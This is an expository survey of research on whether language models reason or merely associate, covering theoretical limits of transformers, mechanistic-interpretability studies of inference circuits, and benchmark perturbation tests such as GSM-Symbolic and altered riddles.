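Here C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n. With V = 20, c = 2 and m = 2, there are at most 4,200 links but at least 601 million paths.

By Theorem 3, the longest path in the same graph has at least c(V − 2m + 1) links (34 in this example), while paths of at most 2c + 1 links (five here) together include every link. Short paths suffice because c new tokens replace the whole context, so no point is far from a start or an answer. Short examples could therefore contain every step a model needs to write much longer ones.

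The theorems show only that the training data contains every needed step. To test whether transformers chain the steps, Nadgir and colleagues trained small ones, with about 0.8 million parameters, on paths from such graphs. The number of examples the transformers needed grew in proportion to the number of links. Some learned more than 95% of all paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion, which memorizing paths cannot explain. A path counted as learned if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

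A further test supports the sceptical view. The researchers cut each path into blocks and replaced the tokens in each block according to a fixed scheme, so that in the second block, for instance, every 4 might become a 1. The underlying structure stayed the same, so a learner that worked out the scheme could have reused in one block what it had learned in another. The transformers gained no such advantage. They needed about as many examples as the larger number of visible links would suggest, so they had learned the visible transitions without learning the structure the blocks shared. For these small networks, "it learns only associations" fairly describes the single steps, although the networks could combine those steps into paths they had not seen.

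### Accuracy and fragility in solving equations

The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to give the answer directly. Another learned to write only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" and "divide both sides by −4". A third also wrote out the new equation after each operation, such as −4(2x + 13) = −132, so that the next step depended only on the last line or two. Other versions wrote out the equation less often, at intervals ranging from every second operation to every seventh.

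In some tests, the researchers replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as "add 5 to both sides", with a fixed probability at each step. This does not change the solution, but a model that works step by step has to detect the random operation and undo it. Each test set had 1,000 equations.

| What the model learned to write | Accuracy without interference | Correct answers, 20% random operations | Correct answers, 30% random operations |
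|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 56.4% | – | – |
| Operations only | 58.7% | 473 | 428 |
| Operations and each new equation | 97.3% | 333 | 190 |

Writing only the operations barely improved accuracy. The model that also wrote each equation was far more accurate, but interference reduced its accuracy more. Nadgir and colleagues attribute this to the operations-only model not really using its steps. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps, and with interference the share rose as high as 35%. For the model that wrote every equation, the share never exceeded 3%.

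The researchers also replaced an equation in the middle of a solution with one from a different problem. Models that often wrote out equations tended to solve the new one. This causal intervention can identify reasoning performed by the model, because the conclusion changed with the premise. It also explains the fragility, since a model whose answer depends on its steps will do worse when someone alters them. However, the training solutions contained no detours, so a model that had practised recovering from them might be less affected.

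Writing more text was not enough by itself. In a second task, the model answered questions about where characters in a story believed an object was. Its accuracy was 86.6% when it restated the relevant locations and beliefs after each event, but 43.8% when it described only what each event had changed. The descriptions of changes were about three quarters as long as the full restatements.

These models had learned from solutions that a program wrote for the experiment, so the researchers also tested whether ordinary reasoning models work from recent text. They restricted the attention of two larger Alibaba models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to the prompt and a sliding window of the latest tokens. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its normal accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on GSM8K, 400 on MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and 900 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Its correct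 solutions averaged more than 990, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens respectively. When it could attend to the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy.

So the recent text contains most of what these models need for their next step. But the models always had access to the question, and losing a quarter of the accuracy is a large loss. Information from before the window can also get through, because each recent token's internal representation drew on the tokens before it. And the test does not show that the models rely mainly on recent text when all of the text is available.

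### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the problem. A model with 60 layers can do many operations in parallel before it produces a token, but it can do at most 60 steps in sequence, each using the result of the last. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, the class TC⁰ roughly describes this situation. It contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input and some gates can take a majority vote. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

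Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is typical of problems that are hard to do in parallel, because the order after each shuffle depends on the order before it. A model that writes down the order after each shuffle needs to make only one easy update at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a logical circuit with T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on problems like the cups. They also helped models work out the output of a circuit, which resembles deduction because the truth of one statement depends on others that depend on still others.

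*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, relates what a transformer can compute to the number of steps it writes. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a transformer whose number of steps grows polynomially with the input can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists often treat these as the practically solvable problems. They believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

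These limits don't prevent a single pass from handling a short argument like the one about Ana's key. They apply when arguments keep getting longer and the number of layers stays the same. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a reasoning task that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only with written steps, but that a transformer can solve without them if its depth grows with the logarithm of the problem's length. Doubling the length then adds only a fixed number of layers.

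### A language model as a universal computer

Results of this type usually show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether any model has them. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and Google, set out to show what existing models can do in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). He noted that a deterministic model with a limited context can receive only finitely many different inputs, which makes it less powerful than a Turing machine. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and used prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. But software outside the model handled some of the memory operations.

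In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues removed this weakness with a Lag system, a simple kind of computer from the 1960s. A Lag system repeatedly finds the rule for the first symbols of a string, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The team derived a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules from a small universal Turing machine, put all the rules in a prompt and checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied each one correctly. They switched off the model's random sampling, so correct single steps guaranteed a correct simulation of any length.

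Each step here is a lookup in a list that people wrote, but the chain of lookups can compute anything a computer can. This is a strong reply to the claim that associations can never apply rules. It is weak evidence about how models normally answer questions, because the researchers supplied the rules and a special way of running the model, in which it receives only the rules and the next two symbols. The simulation is also very slow. Moving one place to the right on a tape of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, which is 980,400 steps for a tape of 100.

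A follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, gives a stronger reason for caution. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) got Meta's Llama 4 to apply all 1,857 rules of a smaller universal system. They then did the same with untrained networks, whose parameters were random, by training only a codebook that translated the system's symbols into inputs that happened to produce the right outputs. All networks above a certain size could be made universal in this way. Since a network that has learned nothing can also simulate any computer, this ability cannot show what training taught a model.

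Lewandowski and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion about published claims that language models cannot plan or reason logically, including one by Kambhampati. They argue that the failures behind these claims show only that nobody had found the right prompt. They are right that such failures do not prove a fundamental limit. But by the same standard, a new laptop with nothing installed can do taxes, because some program would make it do so. People who ask a model an ordinary question need to know what it does with that question, and they cannot learn this from a proof that some other input would have produced the right computation.

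### How errors add up

The proofs assume that every step is correct, whereas real models make mistakes. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and a single error ruins the answer, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step will fail on most arguments of 100 steps. Its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, or after 693 steps if it is right 99.9% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability to handle long problems, although the model is doing the same thing as before with fewer errors.

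The equation solver that wrote out every equation had an accuracy of 97.3% on problems averaging about seven operations, or roughly 99.6% per operation. If that rate had held, it would have solved about two thirds of problems with 100 operations, but its accuracy declined markedly on problems with more than 12 operations, the most it had seen in training. Compounding errors are one reason models fail on longer problems, but here each step probably became less reliable as well.

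A model can go back and correct its errors, as R1-Zero appeared to do when it wrote "wait". If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten before they do any harm, only 0.1% of its steps remain wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 37% to 90%. To repair the deduction, though, the model has to check the step against the premises, not just reach the right answer by ignoring a faulty step. Nadgir and colleagues found that models that wrote out equations less often were more likely to recover from an incorrect one, but these were also the models whose answers depended least on their written steps.

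## What happens inside trained models when they draw an inference

Nadgir and colleagues could swap an equation in the middle of a written solution and see whether the model's next lines depended on it. The argument about Ana's key has no written steps to swap, because a model can go from the premises to "brass" in a single pass through its layers. To learn how the model got there, researchers have to intervene on the pass itself, as they do in the field of mechanistic interpretability.

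### Changing a model from the inside

As a transformer processes a text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation with different parameters. One head might bring in information from the previous word, and another from an earlier use of the same word. These roles develop during training without anyone assigning them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each head does.

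The main method is activation patching. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, explain it with two prompts that differ in one letter:

- All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are
- All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are

"C" follows from the premises in the first prompt but not in the second, where the premises no longer connect. Researchers run the model on the first prompt and store its activations. They then run it on the second prompt and record the score it gives to "C". Next, they run the second prompt again, but replace the activations of one attention head with the stored ones. If the score for "C" rises sharply, that head carries something the answer depends on. They repeat this for every head to find the ones that matter, which together form a circuit.

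In ablation, researchers switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. A circuit is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds with everything else switched off. Ablation can understate or overstate a component's role. A spare component may take over, so the lack of an effect does not prove that the ablated one normally does nothing. Setting an output to zero may also put the network in a state that no real prompt produces, in which case the resulting errors are weak evidence of how the network normally works.

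Probing reads a model's activations without changing them. A researcher trains a small classifier on the activations to predict something about the prompt, such as whether the key belongs to Ana or Ben. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A model that always repeats the last metal mentioned would still have the owner's name somewhere in its activations, because the name was in the input. A probe could find the name, but only an intervention would show that the answer does not depend on it.

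### Induction heads and two-step facts

Researchers at Anthropic described one of the best-known mechanisms, the induction head, in 2021 and 2022. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text that now ends in "Harry", an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and raises the score of the token that followed it. This works for any pair of tokens, including nonsense words, so it is a strict match to an abstract pattern in Hahn and Chater's sense, but it only copies a sequence already in the prompt.

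Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined an inference that requires more than copying from the prompt. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. To trace the computation, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, using units called features that often respond to one recognizable topic. They found a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which led to "Austin" together with features for capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

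The model therefore combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, without writing down the step between them. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so a single answer can come from both an association and an inference. They reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

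### The ABA pattern

A model learns facts about Texas in training, so a stricter test uses words that have no relevant connection. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) arranged random tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. Each prompt gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "lamp tree lamp, cup road cup, fork moon". The correct continuation is "fork". With the examples "lamp tree tree, cup road road", it would be "moon". The model got 95% of such prompts right. An ordinary induction head cannot solve them, because "fork" and "moon" do not appear in the two complete examples.

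Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each complete example with the two words before it. The final "lamp" matches the first word, so the heads represent it as an A, whatever the word is.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect these labels at the end of the prompt and predict that the missing word is also an A.
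3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example and raise the score of "fork".

To test whether the heads really represent A and B, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| lamp tree lamp, cup road cup, fork moon … | ABA | fork |
| tree lamp lamp, road cup cup, moon fork … | ABB | fork |

The two prompts have the same correct answer, and their complete examples end in the same words. If the activations at "lamp" and "cup" carried only the words, copying them from the second prompt to the first would change nothing. If they carry the variable, the model should treat the first prompt as ABB and become more likely to answer "moon", which is incorrect for both prompts. Patching a small number of heads had this effect.

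The researchers measured the change in logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities:

s = (moon − fork after patching) − (moon − fork before patching)

Suppose "moon" has a logit of 9 and "fork" 12 before patching, and 11 and 8 afterwards. Then the score is s = 3 − (−3) = 6. Switching off the heads with the highest scores quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In a control test with low-scoring heads from the same layers, the researchers had to switch off almost all the heads to get the same result.

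This is good evidence that a language model can use something like a variable. Yang and colleagues say it conflicts with Kambhampati's view that language models are "approximate retrieval" engines. They are right about this task, but it requires only checking whether two words are the same, and the patching scores came from 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The heads' outputs also kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the subject of a problem affects how well models reason, as it does in people, but they did not test the idea.

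### Where the variables come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, with one complete example per prompt. They averaged the activations at the example's last word over 1,000 prompts of each pattern. Adding the difference between the two averages should make a network treat an ABA prompt as ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

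| What varied in training | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different words | 100 | 5% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always had the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks trained on only 200 examples failed on new prompts. In the last row, half the words appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could learn each word's role instead of comparing words. These networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts. Li and Webb then reversed the words' roles. Networks trained on 100 words failed, while those trained on much larger vocabularies still succeeded. Two networks can therefore both score close to 100% on ordinary prompts when only one has learned the rule.

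Networks with small vocabularies first learned a solution that did not use variables. Their flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after they had reached high accuracy.

Changing the network's design made little difference to the flip rate, which stayed at about 90% or more when Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. A network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. These results count against the view that a network needs built-in machinery for symbols, at least for a task this simple.

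These networks developed only part of the mechanism that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. They had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule to the unfinished example without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They were also trained only on these patterns. The experiment shows that diverse data can produce variables, but it doesn't show how much of this diversity ordinary text provides.

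### Syllogisms

A syllogism requires a conclusion to follow from premises, whereas the ABA task involves recognizing a pattern. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early heads raise the score of "B", because "B" followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that "B" occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 then lowers its score, which helps the model reach the valid conclusion, "C". Later heads bring "C" to the end of the prompt.

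This circuit was necessary and sufficient when the terms were letters. It also worked when numbers replaced the letters, or when "Each … is" replaced "All … are". With real words it was still necessary, but no longer sufficient for arguments with false premises such as "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues think heads carrying world knowledge interfered. They conclude that the model had learned a transferable mechanism, but not general, abstract logic.

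Even that may overstate what the model does. "C" is the only letter that appears just once in the prompt, so a mechanism that selects the unrepeated letter would also get it right. The same mechanism would complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which is a fallacy. GPT-2 Medium was also not very good at the task. It ranked "C" above "B" in 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

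Chan and colleagues make this objection with a different example, the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". One known circuit outputs "Sam", the name that appears only once in the prompt, and an induction head then copies "made dinner". The conclusion is valid, although neither circuit does any logic. If the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same circuits produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow.

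Chan and colleagues tested 13 pretrained models with 7,600 prompts of each form. Most of the models wrote the predicted sentence for most prompts, valid or not. The main exceptions tended to garble the words, as in "Ann had dinner", rather than avoid the fallacy. A model that draws the conclusion whether or not it follows is not deducing it. However, the researchers did not look inside these models, so they have not shown that the two circuits produced the answers.

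Their results also concern only models that have only been pretrained. Such a model may write a fallacy because textbooks include fallacies as examples of mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that circuits found in these models, like the one in GPT-2 Medium, are the same in models trained to answer correctly.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten models with that further training. They asked whether syllogisms were valid, using 1,280 examples that covered all 64 types. They measured the content effect (CE) by how much accuracy rose when the believability of the conclusion pointed to the right answer:

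CE = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

Each term is the accuracy on that group. Without a chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 100%, 60.9%, 98.0% and 67.5% on the four groups, in order. Its CE was ½ × (39.1 + 30.5) = 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its CE fell to 0.096. For the newer Qwen3-14B, CE fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

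To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations for arguments that a model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. This gave a direction in activation space that represents "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, using simple statements such as "Some dogs are cats". The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated judgments had a similarity to "valid" of only −0.17 to 0.13.

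Adding the direction for "true" changed judgments of validity, and adding the one for "valid" changed judgments of truth. Models in which the two directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. A correction that separated the directions reduced the effect and improved accuracy. These interventions give a convincing explanation of why a model accepts a bad argument for a believable conclusion. But the directions came from the last token before the verdict, so the interventions do not explain how a model checks whether the conclusion follows.

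*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines more of that process in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. It reports that the models compute in separate phases, use specialized attention heads, and pass information on through tokens at boundaries in the text. This organization was similar across models, types of rule and numbers of steps. But the researchers analysed only problems that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version, which were about 75% of the problems for Qwen3 and 35–40% for the other two. The account therefore doesn't explain the models' failures.

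### Arithmetic and everyday situations

Other studies have found mechanisms that look more like collections of cues. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the units that models use to solve short arithmetic problems in a single pass. Many of these units responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 159 and another raises the scores of answers ending in 8. Both raise the score of 158, the answer to 226 − 68, although neither performs the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguished it from both memorization and following a general algorithm.

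With enough of these cues, a model can solve many sums it has never seen. This is reasoning performed by the model, because the answer changes with the numbers, but it will probably be unreliable where the cues are sparse. The models also answered immediately, without writing out the steps that break a long calculation into small ones.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that cues of this kind also explain much of everyday reasoning in both people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible completions. One scenario was "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." Turning around doesn't change where Chicago is. People were right 64% of the time about distant places like Chicago and 58% about nearby objects like a painting.

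| | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 71% |
| Gemma-4-12b (Google) | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |

Gemma-4-12b's answers most resembled people's, with a correlation of 0.89 between their results across the different kinds of scenario. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people but less like them, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Readers may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, much as participants in the Linda problem may have read more into the question than it said. In a second experiment, people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again. This makes guessing unlikely, but we would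 also expect it if they had understood the scenario differently.

Studdiford and Lupyan then patched each attention head in Gemma-4-12b with activations from two kinds of prompt. One used a different relation, such as "South" instead of "North", which changed the correct answer. The other used a different object, such as a mountain instead of the painting, which left the answer the same. They ranked the heads by whether relations or objects affected them more, and found both abstraction-sensitive and content-sensitive heads.

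Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern also held across the 15 models examined most closely. The models therefore contained information about the abstract relation, but the similarity between their answers and people's hardly depended on the heads most sensitive to it.

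The result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it may seem. People's answers depend on content, so removing the heads that respond to content is almost bound to make a model's answers less like theirs. Accuracy, which is more informative, also fell further without the content-sensitive heads, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. But predicting what happens to a glass or a pot of stew requires knowledge of glasses and stews, whereas deduction is supposed to work without such knowledge. A model could rely on content in these scenarios and on variables in the ABA task.

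Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internals of the most accurate models. They suspect that those models are better at choosing abstractions that suit the task, rather than being more abstract in general, but their data cannot confirm this.

### Symbols made of numbers

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose that networks represent symbolic structures even though they contain only lists of numbers. They start with the problem of word order. If a network represents "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 3), and represents a sentence by adding up the lists for its words, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same total.

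One of the paper's authors, Paul Smolensky, proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. Each word is a filler and each position a role, and both have their own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a grid that stands for the pair, and the network adds up the grids. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the columns of the total for "cats … dogs" are (2, 1) and (1, 3), while for "dogs … cats" they are (1, 3) and (2, 1). In general:

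E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here f is a filler, r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure can be present even if nobody could see it by looking at the numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the representations of several kinds of network, including seven language models, and then replaced each network's own representation with the equation's output. The networks' behaviour barely changed. This goes beyond probing, because the network had to use the substitute. The equation also held for new combinations of word and position. After being fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would be unexpected in a network that stored each pair of word and position separately, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

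They could also edit the representations. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". These tests strongly support the claim that symbolic structure can arise from parts that are not symbols. The tests also add to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dispute with the connectionists by showing that ordinary training produces such structure without anyone designing it in.

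Representing a sentence's structure correctly does not guarantee valid inferences from it. A network could correctly represent which part of "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" is the condition and which is the consequence, and still infer from "Sam made dinner" that Ann had lunch. The equation replaces the representation but not the later computation that uses it. To show that a model applies modus ponens, researchers would also have to find what makes it respond differently to "Ann had lunch" and "Sam made dinner".

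### From small models to current ones

Some mechanisms recur across models, but a circuit diagram for one model is not a reliable guide to another. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression of the middle term in two Pythia models and in Llama 3.2 1B, while Qwen2.5 models suppressed it at a different point in the prompt. In larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed, and in more complicated ways.

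The task matters at least as much as the model's size. Researchers choose short problems with one-word answers because they can change one word and measure the effect on one score. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and a circuit for a single token does not explain how the model chose a line of argument or noticed a mistake. Social reasoning also involves more than filling one slot, because it requires tracking what different characters believe. Llama3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest models in which these studies traced an inference step by step, both date from 2024 and answered without a chain of thought.

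## How models perform when familiar problems are altered

Outside researchers cannot trace circuits in the newest commercial models, but they can alter problems that the models usually solve and measure how much the scores change. This is the test with Ana's and Ben's keys on a larger scale.

### What a drop in score means

Changing the names or numbers in a word problem doesn't change the steps needed to solve it, so a model that carries out those steps should do about as well as before. If the wording stays the same except for a fact that the conclusion depends on, a model that repeats a stored answer will get it wrong. Making a problem longer tests whether a model can keep applying a method that it can use on short examples.

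A lower score on the altered version may be due to contamination, where the original problem was in the training text and the model recalled its answer. The score may also drop because the new numbers are harder to multiply, because the new wording is unclear, or by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so its scores on two such sets can easily differ by five points even if its true accuracy is the same on both. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model reasoned, since some shortcuts also work on the altered problems.

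People need to take the same test as models because they also make mistakes when a problem's content misleads them. In a 1981 experiment, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Few would conclude from this that people cannot reason. Human answers also help identify bad questions, because a model's "error" means little if careful adults disagree about the right answer.

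### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwis

The best-known test of this type is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. It tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered sets. Changing only the names had little effect on average, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. GPT-4o, the strongest general model of the time, showed a negligible overall drop.

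The researchers also added clauses that changed the answer. In one problem, a 60-minute call cost $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In a longer version, the price fell again after 25 minutes, which made the total $24. The longest version also took 25% off bills above $10, which reduced the total to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time. Any imperfect reasoner would lose some accuracy as errors compound, but if every step were equally reliable, the drops would get smaller. The longer problems therefore probably made individual steps less reliable too, unless one extra clause added several steps, which Mirzadeh and colleagues say can happen.

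The largest drops came from adding irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini by more than 65% and that of GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning. They added that the scores of a schoolchild who understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they did not test this with schoolchildren.

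### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the part of the experiment that changed names and numbers. They tested 20 of the original open models and used a statistical method that accounted for differences in difficulty between templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in performance.

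They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers n in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The numbers 44 and 58 give a γ of 3.4, while 440 and 580 give 5.4. Four of the eight significant changes disappeared once the analysis accounted for γ. This also weakens the argument based on 21 of the 25 models doing better on the original problems. All 25 took the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would do better on them.

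The eight models failed in different ways. Microsoft's Phi-2 no longer did worse on the altered problems when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not calculate reliably. Google's Gemma-2B improved when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. The original conclusion may therefore be right about two of the 20 models. But a real change can fail to reach statistical significance, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one.

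These models were also small, even for their time. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* points out that all but one of the open models in the Apple study had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rechecked the kiwi result with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. The models' scores dropped much as they had in 2024. Another model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed the remarks and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. For example, a question about a later month included the remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February. On the questions with these 117 remarks, accuracy fell by at most two points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

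Many of the discarded remarks were indeed unclear. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which surely changes his point total. The post argues that models take such remarks into account because a questioner would hardly mention them if they were irrelevant. This resembles the defence of people who misjudge the Linda problem.

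This explanation fits the newer models well but is incomplete for the older ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried prompts with eight solved problems, each containing an irrelevant remark that the solution ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better with these examples and Phi-3 did slightly worse, even though the examples made clear what the questioner wanted. The rerun's filter also has a weakness, because a model decided which remarks were ambiguous and may have discarded the ones that mislead models. A second model kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the two agreed only modestly, although the drop was close to zero with either selection. Asking people to solve all 945 questions would show which remarks are really unclear.

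*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) provides similar evidence for stronger models. It reports the effects of seven types of change to the same 100 problems, each applied at increasing strength. Irrelevant context made only GPT-4o-mini collapse, and the stronger models largely coped with changes of wording and format. By 2026, then, GSM-Symbolic was no longer good evidence that leading models fail at school mathematics when the details change.

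### Riddles without a trick

Newer models do make striking mistakes on another type of altered problem. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday". The question still looks like a riddle, but the answer is now obvious because Monday is the day after Sunday.

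The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each. The models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also tested 100 adults, each of whom answered three original and three altered riddles on paper.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.0% | 86.0% |
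| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 74.8% | 57.4% |

People scored higher on the altered riddles than on the originals, while every model scored lower. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles, the answer assumed a trick that was not there. Overall averages were close, at 65.8% for people and 67.9% for models, so a single score for the whole test would have hidden the difference.

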